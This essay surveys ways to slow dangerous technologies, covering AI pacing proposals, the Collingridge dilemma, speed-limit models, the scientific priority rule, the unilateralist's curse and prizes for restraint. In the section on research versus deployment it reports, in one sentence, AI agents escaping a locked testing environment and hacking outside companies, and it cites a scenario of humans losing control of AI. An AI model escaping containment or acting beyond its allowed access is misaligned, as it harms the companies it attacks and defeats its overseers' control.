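# Ways to slow a dangerous technology: scientific prestige, commercial pressure and coercive world government

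## What slowing a technology means and when delay helps

People slow a technology when they deliberately arrange for it to arrive later, spread less widely or stay unbuilt. States have done this with nuclear weapons and with lasers that blind soldiers, and biologists have done it with their own experiments. Since 2023 public figures have asked for ways to slow artificial intelligence, and lately employees of AI companies have too. They fear that a technology could do great and irreversible harm before anyone understands it well enough to prevent that. Critics fear that slowing it will lose large benefits or pass them to somebody less careful.

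Restraint is the general word for deciding not to develop or use a technology, temporarily or permanently, despite being able to. Whether restraint makes sense depends mostly on what people learn or fix during the delay.

### Kinds of restraint

A delay only changes when a technology arrives. A moratorium is a declared halt to a defined kind of work, for a set time or until set conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the prohibition would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", which makes it a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. Permanent restraint includes no plan to resume. For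 example, the states that joined the 1995 United Nations protocol on blinding lasers gave up the weapon for good, before anyone had used it in battle.

People abandon a technology when they no longer want it, which takes no restraint. Abandonment and restraint look similar from outside, so they are easily confused in histories of successful bans. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans have held, but in *Differential Technology Development* the Oxford researcher Sandberg attributes this to very low demand.

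The newest term is pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. That could mean a full pause or a slower rise in capabilities.

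Limits can apply to research or to deployment, the use of a finished technology at scale. Research is usually easier to limit. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Parson points out that public agencies fund much of it and review proposals in advance, and that researchers in a risky field tend to know one another. Deployment is harder to limit because a product on the market has customers and investors who will oppose restrictions.

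Proposals for slowing AI differ on whether to limit development or deployment. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would freeze development but not deployment, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes close to recommending the reverse. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to build the system quickly and then delay full deployment for a while, because researchers learn fastest about a system's safety once they can test the real thing. This would plainly be the right approach for a drug, which harms nobody while it is locked away. Limiting deployment alone protects less with AI, because an AI system can do damage before its maker releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked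 into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in 1980 that even a government willing to limit a technology would struggle to find a good time to do it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. His best-known sentence, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

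*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed the car's design with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted its effect on city air or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing the roads, refineries and suburbs that grew up around it.

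Collingridge thought control was possible even though prediction fails. He advised people to favour decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. Croy reasonably objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and how much to spend depends on how severe the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody could forecast. Croy replies that ignorance is never total for long. For example, people can predict the effects of electric cars far better than their great-grandparents could predict those of petrol cars.

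The record since 1980 partly supports Croy. Parson notes that many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose effects regulators understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail in ways that are harder to foresee, but they have competent operators and layers of backup. Parson lists AI among the harder cases because the term covers many different activities whose risks depend on how people use them. Humanity has survived every experiment that some experts thought might end it, but Parson cautions that this could reflect either good risk assessment or luck.

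Delay keeps a technology at the stage where it is easy to change, but this gets around the dilemma only if people can learn enough about its effects without deploying it. The car is a discouraging example, because people would probably have learned very little about smog from another ten years of prototypes.

### Whether everything gets built in the end

Delay may also achieve nothing lasting. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg discusses, is the claim that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg also reviewed past bans and found that none was completely effective. Bans work best when the technology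 needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and a single authority decides. A deadly technology that somebody could develop cheaply in a small room would involve no such facilities and no single authority.

The physicist and writer Nielsen (2026) rejects this kind of inevitability in *Which Future?*, arguing that the number of possible designs grows so quickly as technology advances that almost all of them will never be built, however long people explore. That seems true, but it counters a stronger claim than Bostrom's. His conjecture is about capabilities, and many different designs can usually provide an important capability such as flight. Sandberg readily grants that nobody will ever build some simple machines, but finds the point uninteresting.

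A better reply is to accept the conjecture but point out that it doesn't specify when technologies arrive. The order in which they arrive can determine whether the same set of inventions is survivable or disastrous. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, in which case, Sandberg suggests, the New World would have escaped its great epidemics. Nielsen's earlier essay *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives a military example, in which the danger of intercontinental missiles depends on whether an effective missile shield comes before or after them.

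Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies relative to the technologies that protect against them. Speeding up a vaccine therefore counts as much as holding back work on a virus. Because bans don't stop all development, Sandberg would rather see more effort go into speeding up protective technologies. A protective technology might defend against the dangerous one, replace it, or make it safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant.

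Beneficial and harmful research are hard to tell apart. Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both kinds of ends, and Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", though Nielsen admits that this general argument is a rule of thumb. For example, gene therapists want viruses that infect human cells and evade the immune system, and so would somebody planning a pandemic. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone could undo this by training the model further on those viruses, which legitimate gene therapists have good reason to do. Regulators of AI would face the same problem. The AI Futures Project expects most research at AI companies to mix safety work with work that makes models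 more capable. Instead of trying to separate the two, it proposes requiring companies to publish whatever they do with their safety budget, so that they gain no private advantage from cheating.

### What waiting buys

None of this settles how much a given wait is worth. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), models two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing as they scale it up, which is risky because scaling up is irreversible. They also learn by waiting, as time passes, but then the benefits of a good technology come later.

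In the model, a firm chooses the scale of a technology in each period and can never reduce it, so $\ell_1 \le \ell_2 \le \dots \le \ell_T$. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. Society's payoff $v$ rises with scale if the technology is good and falls if it is bad. The firm's payoff is $g(v)$, where $g$ is increasing and convex with $g(0)=0$. This covers firms that take an outsized share of the gains or bear only part of the harm. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what else the firm knows.

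The regulator wants the rule whose worst-case outcome is best, considering everything the firm might learn and every payoff of this kind it might have. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it ran the firm itself with only its own information, and forbids the firm from going faster. The firm pays nothing if it stays below this cap, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives.

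The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee more than the value of the regulator's own plan, because no rule can beat that plan when the firm has no private information. It then shows that society does not lose if the firm learns something and goes slower than the cap. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any slowdown that benefits the firm also benefits society. A second theorem, on commitment, shows that if there are only finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace later.

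This is a strong result about the form a good rule should take, but it doesn't help set the specific limit. The model also has only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it, and its regulator wants exactly what society wants.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. A technology yields 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1. Building it now is worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 500 = 40.$$

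Waiting one period cuts all values by a tenth. If tests in that period always detect a dangerous technology, society builds the technology only if it is good, and waiting is worth $0.9 \times 90 = 81$. If the tests detect the danger half the time, a 5 percent chance of the loss remains, and waiting is worth $0.9 \times (90 - 25) = 58.5$. If nobody learns anything, waiting is worth 36, because society takes the same gamble one period later.

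So waiting helps only through what people learn in the meantime, but with stakes this lopsided, they don't need to learn much. Waiting is better than building now if the chance of detecting a dangerous technology exceeds about 9 percent. False alarms reduce this advantage, which disappears if a test that catches half of dangerous technologies also rejects 23 percent of good ones. A longer wait is not always better. If each further period catches half of the danger that earlier tests missed, waiting two periods is worth 62.8 and waiting three is worth 61.1.

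For a firm that bears only half of any loss, building the same technology now is worth 65, and waiting is better only if the chance of detection exceeds about 29 percent. When that chance is between 9 and 29 percent, society would prefer to wait, but the firm would build unless a speed limit made it wait.

The same example can include learning by doing. Suppose that we learn nothing by waiting but everything from a trial at one-tenth scale. The trial gains 10 or loses 50, and if it goes well, the other nine-tenths follow one period later. This plan is worth 76.9, nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test. That figure assumes that one-tenth of the scale does one-tenth of the harm, which is roughly right for a new pesticide but wrong for an engineered virus that spreads by itself.

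### When the time makes the technology safer

In the example, the technology is good or bad from the start and time only reveals which, but in practice time can also let people reduce the danger. Axios reported that after the July break-ins, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers may have to pace AI so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a bad technology turn good at some rate, and the speed limit is still the best rule.

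The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, splits the danger from AI into a part that builds up every month a powerful model is in use and a part that comes with each step to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged. A pause stops the steps, but the first part keeps growing while existing models remain in use. On this accounting, a slowdown makes things worse if nobody does any safety research during it.

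Delay can reduce risk much more when it is used for safety research. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Suppose a lab instead puts all its computing power into safety research first, then follows the same development path. Because computing power has grown by then, development needs a smaller share of it, and the rest can continue to support safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if the research is only just productive enough to keep the plan within its limits on risk and delay. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years.

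Those figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a lab doing only safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. Reducing the risk to the scenario's ceiling takes nearly six halvings, or about 17 months. At half that rate it would take 34 months, but the whole schedule is only 30 months long. The schedule is that short because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

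### What delay costs

The most obvious drawback of slowing a technology is that people go without its benefits. The think tank IFP says more advanced AI could bring benefits such as faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. To limit this loss, IFP would slow only the kinds of automated AI research that cross a threshold for severe risk, and would move the freed resources to other uses, such as new applications of existing AI.

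Bostrom puts the cost in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it and would have 1,400 with it, if disease and ageing no longer killed anyone much faster than they kill a healthy 20-year-old. If $x$ is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever

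$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, for any $x$ below 97 percent. Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds. Once he lets safety improve with time, waiting is often better, though usually by years in the single digits. The longest waits come when safety research makes middling-to-slow progress: fast progress soon removes the need to wait, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

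The result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. The calculation also includes only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his earlier work, which argues that very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction and future generations count. The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to policy for anyone who gives those generations much weight. On either view, the deaths that occur each day still count against delay.

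A pause can also come too early. Bostrom worries that people will then decide it was pointless and refuse the next one, when it might have helped. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 open letter for a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight. They wrote that stronger systems had done no significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal.

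The effect of a delay also depends on who carries on with the work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Bostrom warns that work may go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states, while chips and algorithms keep improving everywhere. The AI Futures Project accepts that China limits how long the United States can wait, but thinks an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. That helps only to the extent that the rival depends on copying, since a rival that can do the research itself gains the months that the leader gives up.

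## How the rewards of science favour dangerous discoveries

A scientist who decides to wait, like a country that does, risks letting somebody else finish first. Scientists compete largely for credit, and under the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. The rule encourages hard work and openness, but it also rewards a discovery regardless of what other people might do with it.

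### Why science pays in credit

Knowledge is hard to sell because buyers want to see it before they pay, and once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. Patents solve this problem fairly well for a new manufacturing process. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) explains that patents work badly for fundamental research, because its uses often turn up in fields the discoverer knows nothing about.

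Science relies on credit instead. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that scientists' only real property right in a result is other people's recognition that they produced it. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, the economists Dasgupta and David (1985) point out that this reward is compatible with disclosure, because a scientist has to publish to claim the credit, and then anyone can use the result. Credit also costs almost nothing to give, as when a theorem is named after somebody. *Optimists at Heart* (Cook 2022) quotes Dasgupta as saying that prestige has let universities produce knowledge "on the cheap".

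Scientists cannot live on prestige alone, especially when only one of several competing teams wins it. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) therefore describes a fixed salary with extra rewards for being first to a discovery. But the salary depends on credit too. Reputation brings grants, promotion and prizes, and the economist Ryan Hill spoke to Kellogg Insight (2025) of wanting "credit that I can turn into salary from a university". Being first may determine whether a young researcher on a temporary contract gets another job.

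Science gives nearly all the reward for a discovery to whoever makes it first, which looks unfair to a team that finishes a week later. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the practice in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a good way of distributing effort among research programmes. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so it makes sense to reward only the first. Scientists who expect to be rewarded only for winning will look for problems where success is valuable and where they can really improve the odds.

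A much simpler model than Strevens's shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that a scientist who joins a programme raises its chance of success by $q$, and that success brings society a benefit $v$ and earns credit in proportion to $v$. The scientist and society would then both choose the programme with the largest $qv$. If the discovery also does harm $h$, society would choose the largest $q(v-h)$, but the scientist would still choose the largest $qv$ because the harm doesn't reduce the credit. Given equal $q$, a scientist would choose a problem with a benefit of 100 and a harm of 90 over a harmless problem with a benefit of 60, although the harmless one is worth six times as much to society.

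### What it costs to come second

In a passage quoted in *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention. Stein reports in *The Economics of Science* that Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. So a scientist who withholds an important result should expect somebody else to publish it eventually. This weakens the case for restraint, because the scientist gives up all the credit and society gains only the time until another team succeeds. That time may still be valuable if others use it to prepare.

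Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose when a rival team publishes first. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and must deposit their results in a shared database before publication. The database hides each deposit for some months, so Hill and Stein could identify 1,611 races in which separate teams deposited the same structure before any of the deposits became public. The losers' papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Citations to the losers' future work fell too, by 34 percent for novices. Even so, the losing paper got 44 percent of the pair's combined citations.

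Scientists believe the penalty for losing a race is much larger than 21 percent. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations. The biologists also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. Better information might therefore reduce some of the racing. It would probably do less to reassure a scientist who is considering holding back, because the 21 percent figure comes from teams that had already finished their work and were about to publish. Top journals rarely if ever accept a paper when a rival has published the same finding before its submission, and a scientist who deliberately waits is likely to face that situation.

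The fear of losing also makes scientists hurry. Svante Pääbo, who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome, wrote that doing all the analyses for a complete story "leaves you vulnerable to being beaten to the press". In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein compared protein structures that looked likely to attract many citations with structures that did not. The promising structures were 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

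The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that the difficulty of solving promising structures is not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment covering several fields, researchers who believed that a project was competitive also planned fewer quality checks. Hill and Stein measured accuracy rather than safety, but a safety review also takes time, and the pressure to save time is greatest on the projects that a field considers most important.

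### Prizes go to unusual work

Most scientists don't spend their careers on daring projects. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to map which chemicals biomedical researchers had studied together. About 86 percent of the links added to the map repeated a known relationship, 12 percent connected known chemicals in a new way, and 2 percent involved a chemical not yet on the map.

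They call the rarer strategies risky, meaning that the work is likely to fail or be ignored, not that it is dangerous. In this sense, another routine study of a well-known poison is a safe choice.

Papers that introduced a new chemical averaged 12.9 citations, compared with 8.4 for papers that only repeated known relationships. To maximise citations, a scientist should try to introduce a new chemical only if such projects succeed at least 65 percent as often as conservative ones. Foster and colleagues doubt that they do, but couldn't check because failed projects leave no papers. They think scientists take the risk as often as they do because it offers a chance of exceptional recognition. Consistent with this, winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had used unusual strategies more often than typical scientists.

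Prize winners may just be better at picking unusual projects that work, so this doesn't prove that prizes cause anyone to take more risks. The evidence is also mixed on whether scientific rewards favour dangerous research. Everyday career pressure keeps most scientists on familiar topics, where surprises of any kind are rare, but the highest honours tend to go to those who work on unfamiliar ones. Neither citations nor novelty show whether those scientists found a drug or a weapon.

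### Problems too interesting to leave alone

Many scientists would work on a fascinating problem even without the credit. Cook asked researchers who study AI in games what motivated them, and personal interest scored 4.7 out of 5, higher than any other motive. Only 27 people replied, and Cook treats the numbers as anecdotal. None of the conference papers Cook surveyed mentioned personal interest, so it may be easy to underrate as a motive.

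J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. His resistance faded after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found an ingenious design in 1951. At his 1954 security hearing he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead", and argue about what to do with it only once it works. The physicist Freeman Dyson said of the "glitter" of nuclear weapons, "It is irresistible if you come to them as ..." Both men were talking about choices already made, and describing the attraction as irresistible makes such choices easier to excuse.

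Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Dyson and admits to feeling the same attraction. Nielsen finds it extraordinarily seductive to ask whether there is an easy way to make antimatter, a nuclear weapon or a deadly pathogen, but thinks scientists ought to resist such questions.

Warnings can make the problem worse by pointing out where the interesting questions are. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a weapons designer who was worried about terrorism. Taylor told the writer John McPhee how little a crude nuclear bomb would require, but held back important details. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design, though luckily plutonium is still very hard to get.

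### Who worries about a technology

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) held 15 interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, asking researchers and technologists from universities, companies and civil society how they thought about such dangers. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Four-fifths were in the United States and the rest in EU countries, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

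Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes: engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion. Engineering mindset is their term for a curiosity about how things work that crowds out interest in rules and consequences. A senior AI researcher said that thinking about policy was "boring and distressing". Interviewees tended to treat an interest in governance as a personal taste that a scientist could reasonably lack, though few denied that governance was important.

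On self-government, several thought scientists had to help write the rules because nobody else understood the work well enough. They cited the industry consortium that screens orders for synthetic DNA as a model, but noted that the screening was largely voluntary and covered only about 80 percent of orders. All but one, a scientist who worked for the European Commission, took self-government to mean a role for scientists, not for everyone an accident might harm.

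When they discussed incentives, the interviewees criticised companies more readily than universities. One academic who also worked in industry, when pressed for a way to make AI safer at the research stage, hesitated and suggested regulating big technology companies. People who have benefited from academic credit may not be the best judges of its effects. One biologist did describe a direct harm, under the heading of norms. The biologist said that being able to tell what a DNA sequence might do from the sequence alone would greatly help to govern DNA synthesis, but that funders prefer "sexier" research and the work may be very dull.

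Many interviewees had detailed opinions about dangers, often in a field next to their own. A researcher who had absorbed the safety norms of DNA synthesis was "amazed" that protein design had none. A computer scientist said that people building advanced AI knew somebody would have to control it, but "they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job". Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after the dilemma about controlling a technology early or late. Scientists in adjacent fields worry more about a technology but have less power to change it. The researchers closest to it can change its direction while change is still easy, but they often disregard that influence.

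Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and Nathan and Hyams did not try to make their sample representative. They recruited partly through their own contacts, and nobody they interviewed worked in China. Interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Scientists may care more than they let each other see, or the ones who care may be the ones who agree to interviews. The study also dates from before January 2021. Many people close to AI now worry about it in public, as more than 1,200 AI company employees did when they signed a statement on pacing in 2026.

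### Publishing the horsepox synthesis

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that has probably died out in nature. The virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt the virus from mail-ordered DNA fragments for about $100,000, and published their method in January 2018. They hoped the work would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, and a company developing one supported it. Evans also wanted to end the argument about whether anyone could do this. Critics replied that smallpox vaccines already existed, and that the paper would help somebody rebuild smallpox itself.

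By publishing, the team could take credit for the first synthesis of a poxvirus. If they had kept the work secret, they would have received no credit, and another laboratory could have claimed it later. If anyone ever misuses the method, the harm will fall mostly on strangers. The team may well have been right that the benefits outweighed this risk, but their reward for publishing would have been much the same if they were wrong.

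One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had tried to warn the researchers and thought they had no idea how controversial their work would be. Another called the publication an "eye opening moment" for synthetic biologists and said it made the term "infohazard" popular among them. An infohazard is information that can cause harm by spreading.

The journals also disagreed about the paper. *Science* rejected it, partly because it seemed to contain too little new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review, and *Nature Communications* also rejected it. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after its dual-use research committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The interviewee who spoke of infohazards doubted that stricter journal rules would help, because editors would disagree about what is hazardous and authors would go to journals that cared less.

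### When one group is enough

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a risky act to happen when any one of many independent actors can carry it out alone. Bostrom, the philosopher Thomas Douglas and Sandberg gave it this name in a 2016 paper. Suppose that $N$ groups could each do a dangerous experiment, and that each independently goes ahead with probability $p$. One group holds back with probability $1-p$, so all of them hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

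$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p=0.05$ and $N=20$, the chance that at least one group runs the experiment is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent, even though each group is 95 percent likely to refrain. For that chance to fall to 10 percent, each group would need to have only about a 0.5 percent chance of going ahead.

Even if all the groups want the best for humanity and differ only in their honest estimates of the danger, the group that most underestimates it will act. The priority rule makes this worse by rewarding that group. If the hope of credit raises $p$ from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that somebody goes ahead rises from 64 to 88 percent. Important problems also attract more teams, which raises $N$.

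The result depends heavily on the groups deciding independently. Scientists in one field read the same papers and often apply to the same funders, so they tend to make similar decisions. If all twenty groups always made the same choice, the chance would fall back to 5 percent. The formula works better for groups in different countries, with different rules and little contact.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose several remedies. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which should remove some errors, although sharing the details of a dangerous idea may itself do the damage. A group can also ask why nobody else has gone ahead. If others could have done the experiment and chose not to, their restraint is evidence that it is a bad idea, just as winning an auction is evidence of having bid too much. Or everyone can defer to a regulator, a shared norm or a vote. If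 the twenty groups needed a majority before anyone could act, the chance of approval would fall from 64 percent to about one in two billion.

A majority can block a good idea as effectively as a bad one. Suppose the experiment would be hugely beneficial, but each group has only a 5 percent chance of seeing this. If the groups act alone, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will run it. If they vote, it will almost certainly never happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge that history doesn't clearly favour deference, because people who defied their contemporaries brought about much of what now counts as progress.

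In 1984, for example, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that it could inflame the stomach. Most specialists then blamed ulcers on stress and acid, and a vote among them would probably have stopped him. But a mistake would have harmed hardly anyone except Marshall. Scientists have a much stronger reason to defer to their colleagues when a mistake would spread to other people and nobody could reverse it. Even then, a dissenting group can keep its opinion and hold back while it tries to persuade the others, though under the priority rule it may lose the credit in the meantime.

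## Giving prestige to scientists who hold back

The priority rule gives scientists no credit for holding back, so one remedy is to change what they admire. If scientists esteemed colleagues as much for stopping as for publishing, ambitious researchers would no longer have that reason to favour the dangerous experiment. Esteem can also influence laboratories in countries that have no law on the subject.

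The proposals differ in who gives or withholds prestige. Academies and foundations can award prizes, professional bodies can ask for oaths, and funders and journals can reject dangerous research. The public can treat scientists who continue the research as disreputable.

### Honours, oaths and refusals

An academy or foundation could give a prize for restraint to encourage scientists to abandon promising but dangerous projects. Such prizes are rare. Since 2017 the Future of Life Institute has given an award to people who made the world safer and got little thanks for it. The first went posthumously to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

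Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left the project to build the atomic bomb, believed in a "Hippocratic Oath" for scientists. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) describes this as a pledge to use their talents for the benefit of humanity. An oath would probably help young scientists most, by giving them something to point to when an employer asks them to do work they think is wrong. But physicists don't need a licence to work, so no board could take one away for misconduct, as a medical board can with doctors. An oath this general also gives little guidance about a particular experiment. The team that rebuilt horsepox could have sworn it sincerely, because they hoped their work would lead to a safer vaccine.

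Scientists might respond better to credit for identifying a danger and stopping, because it resembles the credit they already want. Journals and colleagues would treat the warning itself as a contribution, as they did when biologists warned against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Scientists would then have a reason to report a hazard early and leave out the method.

A case from 2014 comes close to this. Researchers had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the most lethal toxin known, and no antitoxin was known to work against it. The philosophers Nicholas Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) recount in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that the researchers agreed to withhold the genetic sequence until there was an antitoxin. An existing one turned out to work, and the sequence came out in June 2015. The researchers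 kept their claim to the discovery in the meantime because they had announced the toxin without its sequence.

Leo Szilard found a way to claim credit for the nuclear chain reaction without announcing it. He patented the idea in 1934. Two years later, fearing that German scientists would read the patent, he asked the British Patent Office to withdraw it and secretly assign it to the Royal Navy, according to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*. An academy could also protect scientists' claims by accepting sealed, dated reports and opening them if somebody else published first, but it would have to keep a collection of very dangerous ideas secure.

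Funders and journals have more power than any prize committee, because a scientist without grants or papers soon has no career, but they have been reluctant to use it. In 2005 the board that advises the US government on biosecurity approved a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

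In 2011 the board did object to two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key methods, but it could only advise, and it withdrew the request in 2012 after the researchers revised the papers. They had already done the experiments when the board objected. A funder can intervene earlier, as the US government did in 2014 when it paused public funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

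### How large the honour must be

Suppose that publishing a result earns 10 units of prestige, and that other people notice and believe a scientist's restraint one time in five. If the honour for restraint is worth $H$, holding back pays better only when

$$0.2 \times H > 10,$$

so the honour must exceed 50 units. If 10 units is a paper in a leading journal, 50 is a major prize. There are few of those to go round, and a prize that went to everybody who stopped a doubtful experiment would soon lose most of its value.

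Making restraint more visible is easier than enlarging the honour. If people noticed and believed it half the time, an honour of just over 20 units would be enough. Partial publication also helps. If a paper without its dangerous details still earned 6 of the 10 units, the honour would have to make up only the other 4, so it would need to exceed only 20 units even if people noticed and believed the restraint one time in five. These figures assume that scientists value a one-in-five chance of 50 units the same as a certain 10. A young researcher who needs a job next year would want a larger honour, and a scientist with a strong conscience would accept a smaller one.

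One in five may be too high, because restraint is hard to observe. John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, designed a new kind of artillery and kept the details secret. A reader of *A brief history* commented that we would know if Napier had built a better cannon, but we don't know how much his silence delayed one. Scientists who hid a discovery completely can't appear in any such history. Restraint is also easy to fake. Anybody whose project has failed can claim to have stopped for safety, and a committee would have to examine the dangerous work to check the claim.

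Praising scientists for holding back can also draw attention to the hazard. If an award citation names what a scientist declined to make, readers learn that somebody could make it, much as they learned from Ted Taylor's interview that somebody could make a crude nuclear bomb. A vaguer citation is safer but less convincing.

The acts of restraint that are easiest to honour are often those that withhold the least information. After Hiroshima, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send one of his papers to a researcher at an aircraft company, and he gave his letter of refusal to the *Atlantic Monthly*. He could safely publicise his refusal because the paper had already appeared, and he admitted that the researcher could get it with enough effort.

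A scientist who holds back can also lose the honour if a rival publishes, because the secret is then out and the sacrifice looks pointless. If there is an even chance of losing the honour this way before anyone awards it, it has to be worth more than 100 units instead of 50.

A committee could promise to reward the time gained, whatever happened later. A few years can matter a great deal in a war. The US military built on the work of the botanist Arthur Galston to develop Agent Orange, the herbicide it sprayed over Vietnam. Another reader of *A brief history* argued that the United States probably would not have used it there if Galston's results had been discovered a decade or two later. Galston did not foresee this use, so he did not hold back his work. He later campaigned against the spraying and helped persuade President Nixon to end it.

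### Joseph Rotblat and the bomb

Rotblat is the best-known scientist to have quit work on a weapon. He went to the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, believing that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. In an obituary, *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

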